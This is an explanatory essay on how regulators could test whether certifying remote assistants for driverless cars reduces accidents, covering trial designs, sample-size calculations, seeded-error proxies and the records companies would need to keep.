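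Companies can currently fly drones beyond the pilot's sight under a waiver from the Part 107 rules, with a certified remote pilot in charge. The proposed Part 108 rules would end new waivers, and DLA Piper reports that industry groups want an easy route for existing holders to move to Part 108. If both systems instead ran side by side for a few years, researchers could compare flights with and without certified pilots, though they would have to account for the better collision-avoidance technology that Part 108 requires.

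Crash reports for driverless cars would be more informative if they included whether an assistant had advised the car shortly before the crash, and that person's qualifications. They would still miss mistakes like the one at the school bus, which was a traffic violation without a collision. A regulator would need the companies' records of requests and answers to count those mistakes, and all seven companies declined to summarise these records for Markey.

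## How to test whether certifying AI operators prevents accidents

A regulator could test a certificate for driverless cars' remote assistants by drawing lots to decide who takes the exam first, then comparing the two groups' accidents until everyone has taken it. The study would need about 250 accidents to detect a 30 percent reduction. Getting that many would be hard because remote assistants probably influence only a small share of the cars' crashes.

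### The exact question

Waymo already certifies its own assistants, separately for each type of request. In a letter to Senator Markey, published with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), the company says that an assistant who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must retrain to regain it. An official certificate would add to such training, so comparing its holders with untrained people would exaggerate its benefit.

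Suppose an independent body sets the exam. Candidates answer 200 requests recorded from real cars, and in some of them the car proposes a dangerous plan. The study could then ask this:

*Among assistants who have completed their company's own training, does requiring this exam reduce crashes per 100,000 working hours over two years, counting only crashes in which the car asked for help in the minute before?*

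The two years should start when an assistant is due to take the exam, so that people who fail or resign still count. Anyone who later loses the certificate should also stay in the certified group. Otherwise a company that decertifies people after mistakes would move its worst assistants into the uncertified group, and the certificate would seem more effective than it is.

Crashes per hour that assistants work is a more reliable measure than crashes per answer that cars use. Waymo says its cars resolve most requests themselves before an assistant replies. If certified assistants reply faster, cars will use more of their answers, and crashes per answer will fall even if the number of crashes stays the same.

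The exam could also make assistants slower and more cautious, leaving cars stopped in traffic. So the study should also count long stops, and crashes in which someone drives into a stopped car.

### How many accidents the study needs

With equal exposure in both groups, the precision of the comparison depends on the number of accidents. The rate ratio, RR, is the certified group's accident rate divided by the uncertified group's. If the groups have A and B accidents, the standard error of ln RR is √(1/A + 1/B), or about 2/√D when a total of D accidents splits roughly evenly between them.

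To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, ln RR has to lie 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent. Solving for D gives

D ≈ 4(1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln RR)².

For a 30 percent reduction, RR is 0.7 and ln RR is −0.357, so D is about 247 accidents. Suppose uncertified assistants have 7 accidents per 100,000 hours, roughly the rate for private pilots. The certified group would then have 4.9 per 100,000 hours. The average of the two rates would be 5.95, so it would take about 4.1 million hours to observe 247 accidents.

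| Reduction to detect | Accidents needed | Hours needed at 7 per 100,000 | Hours needed at 0.7 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65 | 1.2 million | 12 million |
| 30% | 247 | 4.1 million | 41 million |
| 20% | 630 | 10 million | 100 million |
| 10% | 2,825 | 42 million | 425 million |

Detecting a 10 percent reduction in accidents requires data on more than 11 times as many accidents as detecting a 30 percent reduction. The number needed is the same when accidents are rarer, but collecting the data takes longer. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time, who together work about 613,000 hours a year. They would need almost seven years to reach 4.1 million hours, and 67 years to reach 41 million.

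Nobody outside the companies knows the accident rate for remote assistants. Driverless car companies reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in 12 months, according to *SB 1246* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Transportation. Only 218 crashes since 2021 had injured anyone, and seven of those caused serious injuries.

If an assistant's answer contributed to 2 percent of the 927 crashes a year, there would be about 19 relevant crashes a year across the industry, and a study would need about 16 years to detect a 30 percent reduction.

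Counting all 927 crashes would make the effect much harder to detect. A 30 percent cut in 2 percent of crashes lowers the total by only 0.6 percent. Detecting a drop that small would take about 870,000 crashes, or more than 900 years at the current rate.

### Drawing lots for the order of certification

Examiners could not test every assistant in the first month, so a lottery is a fair way to decide which centres wait. Suppose 24 centres take part and six more certify their staff each quarter. Each month, researchers can compare the centres that have certified their staff with those still waiting. Changes in weather, traffic and the cars' software affect both groups. Statisticians call this design a stepped-wedge trial.

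Assigning certification randomly by centre is better than assigning it by individual, because colleagues teach each other. If a certified assistant passed on tips to an uncertified colleague, both would improve and the trial would underestimate the effect of certification.

The drawback is that there are few centres; Waymo has four. There are only six ways to choose which two go first, so even if the certificate did nothing, there would be a one in six chance that those two were the safest. Several companies would have to take part to provide enough centres.

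Extra hours also help only up to a point, because accident rates differ between centres. If centres' underlying rates typically differ from the average by a quarter, a simple two-group trial would need about ten centres in each group to detect a 30 percent reduction, however long it ran. A stepped-wedge trial may need fewer centres, because it also compares each centre with its own earlier record.

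The design would give misleading results if certifying one centre affected accidents at another. Zoox, for example, moves sessions between centres when one is busy. If certified centres took over the hardest requests, they could look less safe than they were. Companies whose software assigns requests from a shared pool could prevent this by sending each request at random to a certified or uncertified centre.

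Assistants who expect to fail might also transfer to a centre that certifies later. Researchers should therefore count each assistant under the centre where they worked when the lottery took place.

### People just above and just below the pass mark

If the pass mark is 70 out of 100, operators who score 69 and 71 are probably about equally good, since a lucky guess or two could separate them. If those who scored 71 have clearly fewer accidents, holding the certificate probably made the difference. In this method, called a regression discontinuity design, researchers plot accident rates against exam scores, fit a line on each side of the pass mark and measure the gap between the lines at that mark.

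The comparison only works if people who fail keep doing the job. Under a licence they would have to stop, so they would have no accidents on the job to count. A regulator could solve this by keeping the certificate voluntary at first, or by letting people who fail continue under their company's usual rules until a final deadline.

The design also assumes that only luck separates people just above the pass mark from people just below it. An examiner might break this assumption by giving an extra point to a well-liked candidate on 69. Researchers can check for this by looking for unusually few 69s and unusually many 70s. Retakes cause a similar problem, because persistent candidates end up above the mark. Using everyone's first score avoids this, but it makes the measured effect smaller when people who failed pass later.

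Few accidents will involve people who scored near the pass mark. If one in ten involves an assistant who scored within two points of it, researchers will have to wait for about 2,500 accidents to get 250 they can use.

Even a perfect pass-mark study would not measure the effect of the whole programme. Candidates who score 69 and 71 have both studied for the exam, so comparing them does not show the effect of what they learned. The study also excludes candidates who score 40, although keeping them out of the job may be the exam's main benefit.

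Suppose 100 assistants handle equal numbers of requests. Ninety of them make 10 serious errors per 10,000 requests and the other ten make 30, for an average of 12. Studying for the exam cuts everyone's errors by a fifth, to 8 and 24. The ten weak assistants still fail the exam by a wide margin, and people like the other 90 replace them. The average falls from 12 to 8, a reduction of a third. But assistants just above and just below the pass mark all make 8 errors, so a pass-mark study would find no effect.

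A study could find that certification causes harm, if the certificate makes its holders overconfident. That result would be a good reason to change what certified people are allowed to do, but not to conclude that the exam is useless.

If the lines are nearly flat, so that accident rates barely change with exam scores, raising the pass mark would exclude more people without preventing many accidents.

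### Legal deadlines that arrive at different times

When regulators phase in a requirement, as they often do, researchers can use difference-in-differences, as they did for midwives. California's rules already differ from those of other states. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the state's April 2026 regulations set qualifications and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants. Researchers may be tempted to compare crashes there with crashes in Texas and Arizona.

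Comparing states is difficult because one assistant can help cars in several of them. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, gave the wrong answer that sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin, Texas, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An assistant in Novi also handled the aftermath of a collision in Santa Monica, California. If California's training rule makes these assistants better, Texas benefits too, and a comparison of the two states could show no difference even though the rule works.

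A regulator could avoid this by setting deadlines for individual assistants instead of whole states, for example by month of birth. The company's logs would then show whether each answer came from someone whose deadline had passed.

Deadlines set by company would be easier to enforce, but accidents at early and late companies might have followed different trends even without certification. If the regulator started with the companies that had just had the worst year, their accidents would probably fall anyway through regression to the mean. Companies may also certify people before the deadline, as many crane firms did, which makes it unclear when to start measuring the effect.

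Other rules that take effect at the same time are harder to account for. California's SB 1246 became law on September 30, according to GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *SB 1246* (2026). *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, lists a US driving licence for remote drivers alongside an on-site contact for emergency services and a way for those services to have cars disabled. If cars then blocked fire engines less often, researchers could not attribute the improvement to the licence alone.

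### Seeded errors as a substitute for accidents

Airport security has the same problem as driverless cars, because real bombs in luggage are too rare to show which officers are good at finding them. Many airports therefore test officers by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. At many European airports, officers who find too few of these weapons must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

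Remote assistance would suit this method well. Cars at Motional and May Mobility can propose a plan for an assistant to approve. Researchers could add recorded requests to the queue, some with dangerous plans, and see which assistants approve them. The answers must go only to the researchers, never to a car on the road.

Seeded errors produce data quickly. A study needs about 1,800 of them to detect an increase from 80 to 85 percent in the share of dangerous plans that assistants catch. With 70 assistants on duty around the clock and one seeded error per eight-hour shift, that would take about nine days. In practice it would take longer, because several answers from one person provide less information than the same number from different people.

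The fakes also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of the airport images, and 34 percent appeared to contain a visual flaw or an unlikely scenario. The share was 65 percent for weapons among loose items in a tray and 8 percent for weapons in a bag. If assistants recognised a third of the fakes as fake and caught all of those, but only 70 percent of the rest, their score would be inflated to 80 percent.

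Both groups should get seeded errors equally often. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so the seeded errors themselves may keep assistants alert. If only certified assistants got them, researchers could not tell whether the exam or the seeded errors had helped.

Scoring is less simple than it looks. Suppose one assistant catches 80 percent of dangerous plans and wrongly rejects 10 percent of good ones, while another catches 90 percent and rejects 25 percent. A common measure of skill, d′, converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve, z, and subtracts one from the other:

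d′ = z(caught) − z(wrongly rejected)

The first assistant scores 2.12 and the second 1.96. But Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found that d′ fell when they instructed 31 security officers to raise the alarm more readily, which should not have changed the officers' skill. They point to earlier evidence for another measure, dₐ, which in tasks like this gives false alarms less weight:

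dₐ = √(2 / (1 + 0.6²)) × [z(caught) − 0.6 × z(wrongly rejected)]

By that measure the second assistant is better, scoring 2.04 to the first one's 1.95. Since the choice of formula can reverse the ranking, researchers should make that choice before they see the results.

Asking assistants how much they trust the car is a poor substitute, though it would be easier. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed good AI advice and rejected bad advice, and argue that trust scores do not show this. Twenty of those studies tested novices, so even these measures have had little use with trained professionals.

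### Checking that the proxy predicts accidents

Catching seeded errors is useful only if operators who catch more of them have fewer real accidents. An encouraging precedent is the video test of hazard perception that Queensland, Australia, added to its driving licence in 2008. Horswill, Hill and Wetton, in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*, found that drivers who failed were 25 percent more likely to crash while driving in the following year (confidence interval 6 to 48 percent), after adjusting for age, sex and how much they drove. *Visual motion sensitivity and driving performance and safety*, a review, also links slow responses on such tests to more frequent heavy braking on real roads.

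Tests with recorded cases also partly predict how well people screen for breast cancer. In *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (2019), Chen, James and colleagues compared 447 British screeners' scores on a yearly set of test cases with their results in real screening. Screeners who found many cancers scored higher than those who both found few and called back many healthy women.

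A smaller study shows how such a link can mislead. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* followed 41 screeners. Those who caught more cancers in the test also improved more in real screening (correlation 0.69), but those who were better at clearing healthy women improved less (−0.53). Calling back more women finds more cancers, so the test may partly have measured how readily screeners call women back.

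A proxy can also predict accidents without being useful for judging a course. Naturally careful people may both catch more seeded errors and have fewer crashes. But a course that drills everyone on seeded errors could raise scores without preventing any accidents. The DeKalb students gained driving skill without a lasting fall in crashes. Researchers therefore need to check that accidents fall when training improves the proxy. In the lottery design, the centres where catch rates rose most after certification should also have the largest drop in real errors.

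This check also needs a lot of data. If the better half of assistants had 20 percent fewer crashes than the other half, detecting the difference would take about 630 crashes. Wrong answers to real requests are a more practical outcome to measure. Waymo and Tesla already review samples of their assistants' work, and auditors who don't know who holds the certificate could do the same. They would count the school bus answer as an error, although nobody crashed. The share of wrong answers that lead to a crash would remain uncertain for years.

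### Software updates during the study

In 2022, about 90 percent of requests to Motional's assistants involved unusual stationary obstacles. By 2026, after the cars got better at changing lanes and steering around things, the share had fallen to about 6 percent. An exam written in 2022 would have tested a skill that assistants now rarely need.

A software update can also coincide with a new certification requirement. On December 10, 2025, Waymo notified NHTSA of a software recall covering 3,067 cars. If certification had become compulsory that month, an interrupted time series like the one for crane deaths could not have separated the effect of certification from that of the update.

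Drawing lots solves this problem as long as the two groups' cars get each update at the same time. The problem would return if a company installed updates city by city, in the same order as it certified the centres serving those cities.

A software update may change how much certification reduces accidents. If the software learns to handle the easy cases, operators get only the hard ones, and the exam may matter more or may no longer cover the cases they handle. Researchers should estimate the effect separately for each major version, even though each estimate will be imprecise.

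It isn't obvious when certified people should retake the test. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, ask whether to repeat such tests after every system update or change of staff, and note that testing is expensive. A cheaper rule would be to test some certified assistants on seeded errors from the new version, and retest everyone only if they catch a smaller share than before.

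Safer software could leave the study with too few accidents to finish. If 100 relevant accidents happen in the first year and the number halves every year after that, the total will never exceed 200. A study that needs 250 would never finish, so its planners should estimate the trend in accidents before they start.

### Accidents the assistant could not have prevented

In the Santa Monica collision, a Waymo car going 17 miles per hour braked but still hit a student. The NTSB reports that the assistant then called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb. No exam for assistants could have prevented that collision, and a study that included many like it would hide any benefit of certification.

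Many crashes will fall into this category. The California committee cites research finding that 58 percent of the driverless car crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, writes in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that many incidents happen because the car does not detect that it should request help.

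Researchers should use a fixed rule to exclude crashes that didn't involve an assistant, such as counting only crashes where the car had asked for help in the previous minute. Reviewers who judged blame case by case might excuse certified assistants more readily than uncertified ones. One minute may be too short, because an assistant can send a car down a road where it crashes five minutes later. Researchers could use both a one-minute and a five-minute limit, provided they announce this in advance.

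The excluded crashes, in which no one asked for help, are still useful for comparing states. Certification should not change the number of these crashes, just as licensing midwives should not have changed the number of deaths from malaria. If these crashes fell too, something else was probably making the cars safer.

### One assistant and many cars

A company might respond to certification by assigning each assistant more cars. Suppose the exam cuts errors per request by 30 percent, but the extra workload raises them by 40 percent. The error rate is then 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98 times the original, so the exam appears to have had almost no effect.

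Workload appears to matter. The California committee describes a study by Bogg and Birrell in which people watching automated vehicles did best with five and could cope with up to nine for a short time. With only three, they tended to mistake normal driving for a fault and intervene when they shouldn't. They watched continuously, so the numbers may not apply to assistants who answer requests from a pool.

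Measuring the effect of the exam itself would require companies to keep the workload the same in both groups. A regulator also needs to know what happens when companies can change the workload. The study could fix the workload for the first year and let companies set it in the second, although comparing the two years would be less reliable than comparing the groups within each year.

The sample size formula assumes that accidents are independent, but some share a cause. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, for example, Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and those stops were not independent. If every failure caused three accidents at once, the study would need three times as many accidents, about 740 instead of 247. Researchers should count a widespread failure as one event and report its size separately.

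### When certification changes what people report

Certified assistants may report more of their own mistakes, either because the course taught them to or because they fear losing the certificate if someone else finds out. Suppose certification cuts serious errors by 30 percent, but certified assistants report 90 percent of their errors and uncertified assistants report only 60 percent. Reported errors would then rise by 5 percent, since 0.7 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.05.

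The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because assistants at a company that decertifies people immediately after a mistake have a reason not to report mistakes.

Researchers can avoid this problem by using records that don't depend on the assistant, such as data from the car's collision sensors, police reports and footage from other people's cameras. In Austin, the school district reported the illegal passes, and its buses carry cameras that film drivers who fail to stop. The footage from January 12 also showed five other vehicles passing the same bus.

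Regulators can cause a similar problem by changing the definitions. California used to make companies testing driverless cars report every disengagement, meaning any time someone switched off the automated driving. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the state has replaced this with reports of system failures that force a test driver to take over, because routine disengagements revealed little about safety. The new count is probably a better measure, but a study that treated the two counts as one series would show a large improvement that never happened. A regulator who changes a definition during a study should collect both counts for at least a year.

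### The minimum record a regulator should require

To run any of these studies, researchers would need to link four kinds of record through a code for each assistant and each request.

| Record | Minimum contents |
|---|---|
| Each assistant | Coded identity, employer, centre, start date, hours worked, date due for certification, every exam attempt and score, exemptions, any loss of the certificate |
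| Each request | Time, type, software version, what the car asked or proposed, who answered and how, response time, signal delay, whether the car used the answer, the assistant's workload, whether the request was a seeded error |
| Each accident, traffic violation or long stop | Time, place, injuries, who reported it, any requests in the previous five minutes |
| Each month of operation | Miles and hours driven in each city with each software version, including months without accidents |

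The record must include people who failed the exam or left the job. Without them, nobody could count everyone who was due for certification, and the pass-mark study would include no one who scored below the mark.

Companies already hold much of the data needed for this test. Aurora links every recorded session to the assistant's user identity, May Mobility adds its assistants' proposals to the car's own log, and Waymo keeps a record of every interaction. California collects reports of crashes, miles driven and long stops, and SB 1246 adds more reporting on response times. But the published descriptions of these reports don't mention who answered a request or whether that person was certified.

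The companies told Markey that figures such as the number of requests were trade secrets. A regulator could keep the individual records confidential, let independent researchers analyse them on its own computers, and publish only the totals.

Companies also need to keep the records until the study ends. May Mobility doesn't keep the raw data it streams to an assistant after the session ends, so an auditor could not later check what the assistant saw. The regulator should require companies to save the images the assistant saw for every request that came before an accident, and for a random sample of the other requests.
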